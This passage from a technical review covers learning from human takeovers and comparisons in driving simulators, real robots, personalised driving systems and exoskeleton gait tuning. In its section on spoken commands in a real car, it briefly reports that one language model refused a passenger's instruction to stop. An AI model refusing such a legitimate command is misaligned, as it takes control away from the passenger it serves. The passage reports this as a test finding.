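For comparison, the people themselves reached the destination in 95 to 97% of drives, and the neural network did so in 83%. A standard reinforcement learner with access to the simulator's reward function reached it in 70% of drives after a million steps. Training with Predictive Preference Learning took 12 minutes. After people trained a car for half an hour with Proxy Value Propagation in CARLA, another driving simulator, it completed 73% of its drives.

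With the neural network as supervisor, success dropped from 81% to 42% when the researchers removed the comparisons and kept only imitation. The network needs no display, so showing people the path in advance does not explain all of the gain from predicted situations.

The same method did best with the neural stand-in as with people, but some of the weaker methods scored higher with the stand-in. One older method reached 36% with the network and only 11% with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues found a similar problem in robot manipulation. They ranked six learning methods by performance, first with four human supervisors and then with simulated ones. Simulated supervisors that stepped in at random, or whenever a single action looked poor, did not reproduce the human ranking. One that stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress matched it exactly, though on new human data only 17.5%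 of the takeovers it predicted happened.

### Training on real robots

The closest study on hardware is Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. The researchers added an imitation term to Proxy Value Propagation and trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch, without prior simulation. An operator watched each robot and corrected it with a joystick. Each run took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads.

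In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a 20-metre corridor using only camera and depth images. It succeeded in all 20 trials when the corridor was empty, in 85% of trials with fixed obstacles, in 90% with a person walking around, and in every trial where someone suddenly stepped in front of it. A robot that learned by copying a similar amount of recorded human driving succeeded in 25%, 50%, 45% and 60% of the same four tests. In the other task, which was to follow a walking person, the four-legged robot kept up with sharp turns that nobody had shown it in training, while the robot trained by copying failed every time.

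These results show that takeovers can train a physical machine within minutes, despite noisy cameras and delays in remote control. They are weaker evidence for cars, which move much faster and carry people. The team also tested driving, but only in simulation and with a neural network as the supervisor.

### Is the human's action the better one?

The methods make strong assumptions about the supervisor. Peng and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both state that the human must always demonstrate the right action. Proxy Value Propagation also needs the supervisor to pay attention throughout, because it treats every step without a takeover as approved. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), which presents a related driving method, warns that long supervision exhausts people.

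For Proxy Value Propagation, a theorem shows how the two kinds of human error add up. If the human fails to stop an undesired action in a share κ of steps, takes over in a share ψ of steps, and acts wrongly in a share ε of the steps they control, then the discounted share of undesired actions during training is at most

κ + ε · ψ

With κ = 1%, ε = 2% and takeovers in 37% of steps, the bound is about 1.7%. It applies only during training, while the human is there to take over.

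Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how good human corrections are. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, such as picking up and placing objects. The researchers used a reference policy trained for each task to estimate how quickly the robot would reach its goal after any action. By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. If the same held for driving, the labels of +1 and −1 would be the wrong way round in 30 to 48% of cases.

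Whole takeovers were unreliable too, and 30.1% left the robot further from its goal. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while. The robot's action at that moment was about as good as its actions at other times, so labeling it −1 may punish an action that had little to do with the person's decision to step in.

Driving may well be different, because the participants moved a robot's gripper with a special mouse while watching two camera views, whereas most drivers have years of practice with a steering wheel. The study also measured only how fast the robot would finish its task, so a slower action would count as a mistake even if the person preferred it for another reason.

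On real roads, a takeover is not always a criticism of the car's driving, since a driver may take over simply to leave the motorway. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using assistance systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. They analysed only 6,206 of these, after removing unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

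In 2,031 of the remaining takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision, assuming neither vehicle changed speed, was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the minimum came an average of 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, because braking takes time to build up. A learner that gave every human action a value of +1 would treat that first second of hesitant braking as ideal driving.

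### Acceptable driving and one person's taste

Someone may take over because the car is about to crash, because it has surprised them, or because they would have taken the bend faster. The learner labels all three kinds of takeover the same way. Peng and colleagues encouraged participants to step in when they saw danger, when the car broke traffic rules, or whenever they would have driven differently. Cai and colleagues asked participants to put safe driving first and personal preferences second. Both teams then judged the cars mainly by whether they reached their destination without crashing, a goal that all passengers share. Neither team tested whether a car trained by one participant suited that person better than a car trained by another.

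The same is true of *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which uses experts' takeovers to improve a driving system that has already learned from recorded driving. It aims to improve driving in general. *DRARL* (2025) goes further by looking for another road user whose behaviour explains each takeover, and discarding the takeover as casual if it finds none. That makes sense for a system meant to handle traffic better, but some of the discarded takeovers may be the clearest evidence of what a particular driver likes.

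Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) set out to use that evidence in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their system, based on one already in production, controls a car's speed on a known route. In an earlier road study with it, drivers intervened mostly out of preference rather than because traffic forced them to. They also did so consistently at particular places, such as a few specific bends but not similar ones elsewhere. The new system therefore learns a separate speed for each stretch of the route.

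Because people react late and then overreact, the algorithm does not copy the driver directly. It extends each pedal intervention backwards in time by half its length, up to three seconds, to cover the time when the driver was already dissatisfied. It then averages the driver's speed with the car's and smooths the result. If the car takes a bend at 50 km/h and the driver pushes it to 60, the car will try about 55 on the next drive. If the driver pushes it to 60 again, it will try 57.5.

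In a driving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance compared this system with the original, which does not retain corrections. The drivers were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive version and intervened significantly less often. These measures reflect what each driver thought of the result, which a success rate does not. The simulated route contained no situation that forced a takeover, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a preference. On real roads, the system would first have to separate preferences from necessary takeovers, and the researchers propose using a neural network classifier to do this.

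## How do newer systems fit a driving style to one passenger?

The system of Schwager and colleagues learns one driver's speeds on one known route. Four systems from 2026 aim to learn a passenger's driving style more generally, each from a different kind of input. The planner of Mo and colleagues uses a monitor that scores the passenger's emotion. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) uses the passenger's comparisons between drives. *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires* (Lim, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a questionnaire. The system of Wang and colleagues combines a written profile with instructions in everyday language.

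Of the four systems, only the one based on emotion scores and the one based on comparisons keep updating their model of the passenger. The other two set the driving style from information collected beforehand. All four ran only in simulation, but Cui, Yang and colleagues had already used a real car to test a system that takes spoken commands (*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, 2023).

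| System | What the passenger supplies | What changes in the car | When it changes | Who or what took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Emotion scores | Weights on speed, acceleration and motion sickness | After every eight episodes | Three simulated passengers |
| Theiner and colleagues | Comparisons between two drives | Five weights on acceleration and jerk | After every comparison | One simulated passenger |
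| Lim and colleagues | Questionnaire answers | Minimum gaps to other vehicles | Once, before driving | Answers for assumed driver types |
| Wang and colleagues | A profile and optional instructions | Speed and steering | Profile: before driving; instructions: during the drive | 30 drivers in a simulator, ten raters |
| Cui and colleagues | Spoken commands and feedback | Target speed and steering settings | Commands: within seconds; memory: after each trip | Drivers in a real car, off public roads |

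### Learning from how a passenger seems to feel

The planner of Mo and colleagues looks ten seconds ahead and chooses the controls with the lowest total cost. The cost of each quarter-second step is

½ (w_v J_v + w_M J_M + w_a J_a) + ½ J_collision

J_v grows as the car's speed falls further below its maximum of 25 m/s, J_M grows with the passenger's motion sickness, and J_a grows with the square of the acceleration. The learner adjusts the three weights w, which each start at one third.

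Motion sickness needs its own model because it builds up over time and can't be predicted from the acceleration at one moment. The planner predicts sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), using two parameters that describe how susceptible the passenger is. Mo and colleagues assume that the car is given these parameters, along with whether the passenger is looking inside the car, looking out or keeping their eyes closed.

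For each update, the learner uses the volume removal rule to choose up to eight pairs of past episodes, then compares the average emotion scores within each pair. The car never has to repeat a situation because these drives have already happened, but the traffic may have differed between the two drives. If a passenger felt better because the road was emptier, the learner would still attribute the difference to speed, acceleration and sickness. The full run of 256 episodes would take one passenger up to four hours and 16 minutes.

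A different formula calculates each of the three simulated passengers' emotion scores. Alice's score is the car's speed. Bob's is the speed minus penalties for acceleration and sickness. Zoey's also rises with speed, but it drops sharply once her sickness score reaches 1. Mo and colleagues simulated each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, which made nine scenarios. For each scenario, they then compared the learned weights with the initial equal weights on the same four test drives.

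Average emotion improved in seven of the nine scenarios. Each average covers only four test drives, so a single drive could determine whether it rose or fell. For Alice with low or medium susceptibility, emotion improved in just one of the four drives, but by enough to raise the average. For Bob with medium susceptibility, one bad drive lowered the average from 15.8 to 15.1.

The learned weights also do not reliably show what the passenger cares about. Bob's formula is the same at every level of susceptibility to motion sickness, yet the learned weight on sickness was 0.81 when his susceptibility was low and 0.03 when it was high. Acceleration causes sickness, so drives that are bad on one measure tend to be bad on the other, and the learner can fit the same comparisons by putting the weight on either.

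This overlap may be why the full set of three features did no better than a smaller set. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment with only speed and acceleration, and again with only speed and sickness. Each two-feature version achieved the highest average emotion in four scenarios, while the full version did so in only one. The features still had distinct effects on the ride. Without the acceleration feature, the car accelerated and braked about 28% harder on average than it did with all three.

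### Why a weighted sum failed for Zoey

Zoey's emotion score is the speed divided by 25, a number between 0 and 1, as long as her sickness is below 1. At 1 or above, it is −1,000 times her sickness. With high susceptibility, her average emotion fell from 0.746 under the initial weights to −33.25 under the learned ones. Her sickness stayed below 1 in three of the four test drives. In the fourth, it peaked at only 1.079 but was at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds of the one-minute drive, which brought that drive's average emotion to −135.2.

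The planner assigned much lower costs to the same events. As sickness rises from 0.75 to 1, J_M climbs from about 0.02 to 0.78, but its learned weight was only 0.059, so the weighted passenger cost of each step rises by about 0.045. Driving at 19 m/s instead of 16 m/s, with a weight of 0.61 on speed, lowers that cost by about 0.044, so the two changes nearly cancel out. For Zoey, the extra speed is worth 0.12, while crossing the threshold carries a penalty of more than 1,000.

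The comparisons did not capture this difference in scale, because each one records only which drive was better. The learner gets the same data when a drive scoring 0.75 beats one scoring −135 as when it beats one scoring 0.74. Putting more weight on sickness would have made threshold crossings rarer, but would also have slowed the car on drives where Zoey was in no danger of feeling sick. Mo and colleagues note that their method does not impose the threshold as a constraint.

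### What the safety supervisor prevented

Besides the fixed weight on collision risk, the car has a separate safety supervisor. It checks the planned movement over the next 1.5 seconds and replaces the command if it predicts the car will leave the road or come too close to another vehicle. It intervened in 1.621% of the learning steps. The car had no collisions in 2,304 learning episodes and 1,188 evaluation episodes. In 49 steps, however, none of the supervisor's available commands passed the check, so it chose the one that would delay the predicted violation longest.

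Even when the car avoided collisions, the ride was sometimes too rough. The car exceeded its motion limits in 106 steps. In 90 of these, the planner found no solution and used a simple default command instead, and in the other 16 the supervisor intervened. The largest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², which is stronger than gravity and more than five times the limit of 2.2 m/s². The limits apply to the planner's normal solutions but not to the default command or the supervisor. Mo and colleagues write that both of these must also stay within the limits before the system is tried in a physical car.

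### Starting from how other people drive

Few passengers would sit through hours of driving while the car learns. Theiner and colleagues reduce the number of drives by starting the learning algorithm with a rough estimate of good driving before the passenger's first answer. Their planner has five weights to tune: speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, forward jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and sideways jerk.

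The rough idea comes from recordings of how fast various people drove along a track. A Gaussian process models the range of speeds at each point, and a simulated drive scores well if its speeds are likely under this model. The learner uses 100 of these simulated drives, which need no passenger, 80 mainly to explore settings it is uncertain about and 20 to look for the best settings. The passenger starts comparing pairs of drives only after these simulations.

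In the version that worked best, the value of a setting is the sum of two functions, g + δ. The recordings determine g, and the passenger's answers determine δ, the correction for this one person. The probability of an answer is then

P(A over B) = Φ[(g_A − g_B + δ_A − δ_B) / √(V + 2σ²)]

where g_A and g_B are now the estimates from the recordings, V is the variance of the difference between them, and σ is again the size of the random error in a person's judgement. If A is ahead by σ in total, the formula gives a 76% chance of the answer "A" when the estimates are certain (V = 0), but only 69% when V is 2σ². An unexpected answer therefore changes the personal correction less when the estimates were shaky to begin with.

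Theiner and colleagues also tried treating the recordings and the answers as two correlated sources of equal standing, which requires the learner to estimate the correlation from the data. This gave less consistent results, probably because a few answers are not enough to estimate it well.

The researchers tested the methods on a simulated passenger in five runs. A learner that used only comparisons needed 10 to 15 of them, or 20 to 30 drives, to match the settings the new methods had found before their first comparison. The new methods also proposed fewer poor settings, which would spare a real passenger some unpleasant drives.

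However, the test favours the new methods because the simulated passenger always prefers the drive that more closely resembles one person's recorded driving. The starting model and the passenger's taste thus both come from recordings of people driving. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies in which people preferred an automated style similar to their own and two in which they preferred a more defensive one. For a passenger who wants the car to drive more gently than most people do, the recordings would be a worse starting point, and the saving could be smaller.

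### Limits instead of weights

A hard limit on sickness would have suited Zoey better than a weight, because no gain in speed can outweigh a limit. Lim and colleagues build their planner around hard limits on the distance to other vehicles. Each item in their questionnaire describes a situation with one other vehicle. It gives that vehicle's size and lane, what it is doing, whether it is ahead or behind, whether the user's car is slower or faster, and what the user's car is doing. These attributes allow 216 combinations. For each item, the user chooses the smallest acceptable gap, in steps of five metres, or answers "I don't care".

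Twenty times a second, the planner evaluates manoeuvres such as moving into the right lane behind the vehicle there. For each manoeuvre that fits the current traffic, it searches for a path over the next three seconds that keeps the preferred gaps. Among the manoeuvres with such a path, it picks the one that keeps the car closest to 60 km/h.

In 30 simulated drives on a two-lane road, with the other vehicles 15 metres apart, the car kept the preferred gaps 100% of the time. Two planners that ignored the questionnaire kept them 52% and 57% of the time. The preferred gaps left too little room to overtake, so the car mostly stayed in its lane and averaged 12.5 m/s, while the other two averaged more than 16 m/s. With vehicles 25 metres apart, the car kept the gaps 99.86% of the time, but a planner that ignored the questionnaire kept them 100% of the time.

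These figures count the same gaps that the planner takes as constraints, so they show that it follows the answers, but not that anyone would enjoy the ride. Lim and colleagues based the answers on an assumed type of driver, conservative or aggressive, and nobody then judged whether the gaps felt right during a ride. The planner also does not learn during use, so a user who finds a chosen gap too small would have to change the answer.

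### A profile and a request

Wang and colleagues try to predict a person's driving style from a description of them. Thirty drivers completed 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. One neural network turns a driver's profile into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of their driving. Training makes the two lists similar if they belong to the same driver and different if they don't.

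The car runs on a model that uses camera images and text to plan a path. Wang and colleagues added a component that makes small corrections to the speed and steering based on the numbers from the passenger's profile. Reinforcement learning rewards corrections that bring the car's actions closer to what that person did in the same situation.

After training, the car needs only a person's profile, so it can attempt the style of someone whose driving it has never recorded. The researchers trained it on 25 drivers and kept five for testing. They grouped all the drivers by their driving data and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group. It did on 11 of 12 routes for each of two drivers from the training set, and on 10 of 12 for each of two new drivers. An older method, which adjusts the balance between speed and comfort, matched the right group on 25 to 58% of routes.

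Ten evaluators also compared the car's driving with each driver's own recordings, and their average similarity ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. Both measures assess similarity to a person's own driving, so they don't show whether that person would want to be driven the same way.

The passenger can also give an instruction, such as "I'm in a rush". For training, a large language model translated each instruction into weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, and into limits such as the minimum time to collision. Experts then reviewed the results. In tests, the car averaged 7.7 m/s under aggressive instructions and 6.2 m/s under conservative ones. Its efficiency score was 19% higher under aggressive instructions, compared with a 4% difference for the unmodified driving model.

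The aggressive style reduced safety because it let the car accept a shorter time to collision. The overall driving score was 79.5 under aggressive instructions and 82.7 under conservative ones. In emergency braking, an aggressive instruction lowered the score for one driver's profile from 95 to 84. An instruction changes the current drive but not the stored profile, so a passenger who is always in a hurry would have to say so on every trip.

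### Spoken commands in a real car

Talk2Drive, the system of Cui and colleagues, stores earlier requests. It converts the passenger's spoken command to text and sends it, with information about traffic, weather and the speed limit, to the language model GPT-4 on a remote server. GPT-4 writes a short program that sets the car's target speed and how far ahead it aims when steering. The car checks the program's format and settings before running it, and rejects a target speed above the limit.

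After a trip, the passenger can comment, for instance that the car was a little too fast. The car stores the command, the program and the comment as text in that passenger's profile, and GPT-4 receives this record with the next command. If comments conflict, the most recent one takes priority. This is online learning without an explicit reward function or any change to the model's weights. GPT-4 interprets the record again with each new command.

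The researchers installed Talk2Drive in a Lexus, with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. The highway and intersection tests were on a former airport runway and the parking tests in a stadium car park, according to Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*. Participants did not know whether they were using Talk2Drive or a simpler system that reacted to keywords. In the highway tests, when they only hinted at what they wanted, such as by mentioning motion sickness, they took over in 77% of trials with the keyword system and 31% with Talk2Drive.

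That comparison mainly tests how well the car understands language. Cui and colleagues tested the memory separately by having three drivers use Talk2Drive in the car park with and without the memory. With it, the share of trials with a takeover fell from 14% to 7% for one driver, from 23% to 8% for another and from 29% to 18% for the third. The car followed a preset path in these trials and changed only its speed, according to *LLM4AD* (2024). The memory test is therefore evidence that a real car can learn three people's preferred speeds in a car park, which is much simpler than learning how they want it to merge or overtake.

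GPT-4 took about 1.6 seconds to respond, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 44 metres. Cui and colleagues consider this acceptable when nothing is urgent. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested the same software, without its memory, on four language models that have since been superseded, using 30 commands spoken into a laptop. Some models answered in under a tenth of a second, but others took many seconds, and one refused an instruction to stop. Passengers would therefore need a stop control that does not depend on a language model.

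### What Tesla has announced

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in July 2026 that the company's cars would start to remember each person's interventions and adapt to individual preferences, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026). He was answering a complaint that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-supervised system, sometimes leaves a clear fast lane or carpool lane for a congested one. A month earlier, he had said that the system would soon remember where people like to park, according to 华尔街见闻's *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光* (2026).

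Musk gave no date or method in his July reply. Until then, Tesla's cars had used essentially the same driving logic for every owner, apart from menu settings such as whether to use carpool lanes. The plan also depends on a driver who can intervene. Passengers in driverless taxis do not take over the controls, so a taxi company would need another form of feedback.

In a driving simulator study by Schwager and colleagues, several of whom work at Porsche, 34 of the 43 drivers were more satisfied with the system that learned from their interventions than with the original, and six were less satisfied. The average rating rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Drivers corrected the original system for 55% of the driving time, compared with 23% for the learning system. Everyone drove the original first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

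The most common complaint was that the car did not explain what it had learned. It might display a set speed of 70 km/h but drive faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Several drivers rated the original system higher for this reason, even though they preferred the new one's speeds. The car also learned from accidental interventions, and the drivers affected found it irritating to undo the effects. Schwager and colleagues suggest adjusting the speed only where a driver intervenes consistently over several drives. This would filter out most accidental interventions but make the car slower to adapt.

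## How did a walking exoskeleton for people with paralysis learn gaits from comparisons?

A person with paralysed legs cannot correct a walking exoskeleton's steps the way a driver can correct an automated car's learned speed with a pedal, so the learning algorithm has to rely on what the person reports after each short walk. Tucker and colleagues developed CoSpar on the Atalante exoskeleton to learn from such reports. It adjusts one or two settings of the walk, such as step length. A year later, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to six settings with a successor, LineCoSpar. Able-bodied people took part in the original experiments with both methods, and two people with paraplegia later used LineCoSpar.

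### A machine that supplies the effort

Atalante, an exoskeleton developed by the French company Wandercraft, has three motorised joints at each hip, one at each knee and two at each ankle, according to *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons* (2019). Many other exoskeletons either require crutches for balance or avoid them by moving at only about 5 cm per second. *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018) describes Atalante as the first to give people with paraplegia a dynamic walk with their hands free. In a dynamic walk, the body tips forward and the next step stops the fall. Atalante walked at about 10 cm per second in early tests.

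Each gait consists of 12 planned movements, one per joint, that repeat as the machine walks. A computer program finds the movements that minimise some quantity, often the mechanical energy needed to cover a given distance. The movements must also form a cycle that continues through the jolt of each footfall. In principle, engineers could have the program minimise discomfort instead, but nobody knew how comfort depended on the program's settings. The program also takes too long to run between trials, which is one reason CoSpar chooses from a library of gaits computed in advance.

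The wearer's energy use can't replace their opinion of a gait, because Atalante's motors do the walking. *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) reports an experiment in which eight able-bodied people walked in Atalante while a device measured their breathing. Under full assistance, they used about as much energy when they tried to follow the gait as when they stayed passive. They used more when the controller let the hips and knees stray up to four degrees from the planned path and they tried to stay on the path themselves.

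The wearer's energy use in Atalante therefore depends mainly on how much of the work the exoskeleton does. Under full assistance, a jarring walk may take as little effort as a smooth one. The breathing experiment could not test this directly, because it kept step length and duration the same for everyone and did not ask about comfort. But it helps to explain why the energy readings in the CoSpar experiments did not show which gaits people preferred.

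### CoSpar, one trial at a time

For the main experiment, the library held gaits with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm, about 7 mm apart. Tucker and colleagues based the spacing on how small a difference users could distinguish. CoSpar models the value of each step length to the wearer with a Gaussian process, using this kernel for two step lengths x and x′:

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

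Here s² sets how much the values vary overall, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between them weakens with distance. Tucker and colleagues set ℓ to 3 cm, so the correlation is 0.97 for neighbouring step lengths, 0.61 for step lengths 3 cm apart, and almost zero for the two ends of the range. Because of these correlations, the wearer does not have to try all 15 step lengths.

CoSpar chooses the next gait by drawing one complete value function at random from the posterior and selecting the step length where that function is highest. It draws more probable functions more often, so the chance of trying a gait roughly equals the posterior probability that it is the best. This method is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling.

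Suppose only two step lengths are available. The model estimates the value of 13 cm at 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the value of 17 cm at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two values are independent, the random draw puts 17 cm ahead about 31% of the time because its value is so uncertain. If further answers leave both estimates the same but reduce the standard deviation for 17 cm to 0.1, this happens about 8% of the time.

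Posterior sampling aims to keep the total regret low. Regret is the gap in value between the wearer's best gait x* and the gait they actually get, x_t, added up over all trials:

Regret = Σ [f(x*) − f(x_t)]

The volume removal rule chooses driving questions only by how informative the answers will be. That works for someone watching clips on a screen, but an exoskeleton wearer has to walk in every gait the learner chooses. CoSpar therefore spends few trials on gaits that already look bad, so it estimates the wearer's preferences precisely near their favourite gait and only roughly elsewhere.

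After each walk, the wearer compares it with the previous one or answers "no preference", which adds no data. CoSpar builds on an older algorithm, Self-Sparring, which tries new gaits in separate pairs and so gets ten answers from 20 trials. CoSpar also compares each gait with the one before, so it can get 19. In simulations with 150 trials each, the version with separate pairs learned the slowest.

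If the wearer suggests a longer or shorter step, CoSpar treats this as a change of 2 cm, or 1 cm for "slightly". It can give a suggestion less weight than a comparison between two gaits the wearer has tried because, as Tucker explains, a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. The weight can be reduced by assuming a larger random error. If the assumed error is doubled, a gait that is truly better by the original σ wins only 64% of comparisons under the probit model instead of 76%, so the suggestion changes the model less.

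Suggestions sped up learning in every simulated setting Tucker and colleagues tried. However, the simulated users based their suggestions on the slope of the true value function, so they knew which direction would improve the gait. Real wearers have to guess how an untried gait would feel, so their suggestions may speed up learning less.

Finally, CoSpar updates the posterior with the new comparison and any suggestion. It finds the most probable value function and fits a multidimensional bell curve around it. Then the next trial begins.

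The model's settings for the human experiment imply that, for a typical difference in value, a wearer would pick the better of two neighbouring step lengths in about 72% of comparisons. Between the shortest and longest steps, the wearer would pick the better one more than 99.9% of the time. The model therefore allows for uncertain answers about similar gaits, but if a wearer misremembered a very different gait, the answer could badly distort the model's estimates.

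### Fifteen step lengths, three wearers

Three able-bodied people took part in the main experiment. After five of the 20 trials, CoSpar had narrowed each wearer's preference to a fairly small range of step lengths. By the end, it had found a slightly different favourite for each wearer.

Tucker and colleagues then had each wearer walk with three more step lengths, taken from the top, middle and bottom of the model's estimates, in random order and without telling them which was which. All three wearers ranked them in the order the model predicted. A wearer who guessed would have a 1 in 6 chance of matching that order, so the chance of all three matching by luck was 1 in 216.

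The model could therefore distinguish good step lengths from bad ones for each of the three wearers. The ranking was too coarse to show whether the model had found each wearer's best step length, because nobody compared their favourite with the step lengths closest to it. The wearers also did not try each other's favourites, so the experiment does not show how much they gained from a personal setting rather than a shared one.

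One of the three wearers then tested pairs of settings. The first pair combined step length with ten step durations between 0.85 and 1.15 seconds, giving 150 possible gaits. The second combined step length with six step widths between 25 and 30 cm, giving 90. After 20 trials with each pair, the wearer's blind ranking of three gaits again agreed with the model. These results are for very slow walking, since even the longest and quickest steps cover only about 21 cm per second.

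### Six settings, one line at a time

CoSpar estimates the value of every gait in the library and updates all the estimates after each trial. With ten options per setting, two settings make 100 gaits, but six make a million. CoSpar also needs a table of how each gait's value relates to every other's, which for a million gaits contains a trillion numbers. Tucker and colleagues found that CoSpar was inconveniently slow with four settings and unusable with five or more.

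LineCoSpar avoids this by considering only a small selection of gaits in each trial. It draws a line in a random direction through the space of settings, passing through the gait with the highest estimate so far. Moving along the line changes several settings together, which might make the steps longer, slower and narrower, for example. LineCoSpar picks equally spaced gaits on the line, adds every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested, and computes the posterior for these gaits alone. It then chooses one by posterior sampling and draws a new line for the next trial.

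If the line has m gaits, the number of gaits to consider in trial t is at most

m + 2(t − 1)

because each earlier trial adds one gait the wearer tried and at most one they suggested. With ten gaits on the line, trial 30 involves at most 68 gaits and a table of fewer than 5,000 numbers. The total grows with the number of trials but not with the number of settings.

Each line passes through the best gait found so far, so the search never loses it. But a random line may contain no better gait, and then the trial makes little progress. Suggestions can help because the wearer can suggest changing any one setting, and the resulting gait need not be on the line. Searching along lines is especially efficient when preferences for different settings are linked, for instance if people who like short steps also like quick ones.

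LineCoSpar also replaces CoSpar's probit curve with a logistic one, which worked better in tests. The logistic curve gives more probability to very surprising answers, so a single mistaken answer affects the estimates less. In simulations with six settings, LineCoSpar chose good gaits after about 20 trials when it also received suggestions. As in the CoSpar simulations, the simulated users suggested only changes that improved the gait.

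Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton then tested the method on Atalante. The gait settings were step length, duration, width and maximum height, plus how far the pelvis tilted sideways and forwards. A session took about two hours, half of which was spent fitting the exoskeleton and explaining the procedure. Each person completed 30 trials and could repeat a gait before answering.

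Tucker and colleagues then tested the learned gaits without telling the participants that the learning phase had ended. In six more trials, each participant compared the gait that LineCoSpar rated best with four random ones. Four participants preferred the learned gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once. In total, participants preferred the learned gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, compared with about 12 expected from guessing.

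Four comparisons are weak evidence for any one person, because someone answering at random would choose the learned gait all four times in one case out of 16. The participant who preferred it only once may have changed their mind during the hour or found the gaits hard to tell apart, or the estimate of their preferences may still have been poor after 30 trials. The random gaits were also a weak baseline. A clinic would want to know whether the learned gait is better than a sensible default or one chosen by an experienced operator.

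Tucker later made a similar comparison for turning on the spot, with one able-bodied person. The turn had six settings, with 275,400 possible combinations. After 100 trials, the last 50 with LineCoSpar, the learned turn was 20 degrees per cycle of two steps, close to the 22.5 degrees an expert had reached in about two months of tuning by hand. Both step durations were within 0.02 seconds of the expert's. However, the learned turn lifted each foot 5 cm, while the expert's setting was zero, and it shifted the body's centre of mass in the opposite direction. The expert judged the two turns comparable, but there was no blind test.

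### Tipping forward or staying balanced

The six participants' favourite gaits differed widely, with step lengths from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the whole range available. Tucker and colleagues looked for a physical property that would explain these preferences by comparing two measures of how the wearer and machine keep their balance.

Tucker and colleagues checked how often wearers preferred the gait with the smaller value on each of two measures. The first is the distance between the centre of mass and the centre of pressure, the point where the ground's upward push is centred. When the two stay close, the walk is closer to static, meaning the body remains balanced over its feet and could almost stop mid-step. The second is the distance between the swinging foot and the place where it should land. The researchers treat a small distance here as a sign of a more dynamic walk.

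They also fitted a formula that combines the foot-placement distance with three other terms, for the position and speed of the centre of mass and the speed of the centre of pressure. They tested it by predicting each wearer's preferences with a version fitted only to the other five wearers.

| Wearer | Preferred step length | Checks won by the learned gait | Predicted by dynamic measure | Predicted by static measure | Predicted by fitted formula |
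|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 cm | 3 of 4 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 13.6 cm | 4 of 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 13.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 12.7 cm | 1 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 16.1 cm | 4 of 4 | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 17.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 37.5% | 75% | 87.5% |

Wearers 1 and 5 differed most clearly. Wearer 1 preferred gaits in which the centre of mass moved well away from the centre of pressure, while wearer 5 preferred gaits that kept the two close together. Step length alone would not have revealed this difference, because wearer 1 took the shortest steps of any wearer but preferred the more dynamic gaits.

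Tucker and colleagues write that the dynamic measure and the fitted formula both capture the preferences of five of the six wearers. Their percentages support this only for the formula, which predicted more than half of the preferences of everyone except wearer 5. The dynamic measure alone predicted more than half for only three wearers, and the static measure did better for wearer 6.

The formula is hard to interpret. Two of its four average weights are negative, and because of one of them, a gait scores higher the further the centre of mass is from its target. That may be an accident of the sample, since there were so few comparisons to fit. The contrast between wearers 1 and 5 is more useful because it suggests that no single measure of balance would suit everyone. Tucker and colleagues conclude that engineers should include both more dynamic and more static walks in gait libraries.

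### Two people with paraplegia

Tucker and colleagues expected people with paraplegia to have different preferences from able-bodied wearers. This is reasonable because an able-bodied person can feel their feet land and tense their legs against a movement they dislike, while someone with a complete spinal cord injury cannot move their legs and may have to judge a gait mostly by how it affects their upper body.

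Tucker's thesis describes a later trial with two people who had complete motor paraplegia, from injuries at the tenth and fifth thoracic vertebrae. One had already spent more than 300 hours in Atalante and the other fewer than 30. Both used a gait library certified for clinical use in Europe, with three settings: step length, steps per minute, and a forward or backward shift in the assumed centre of mass. The engineers included the shift because standard body measurements are a poor guide to weight distribution in people with paraplegia.

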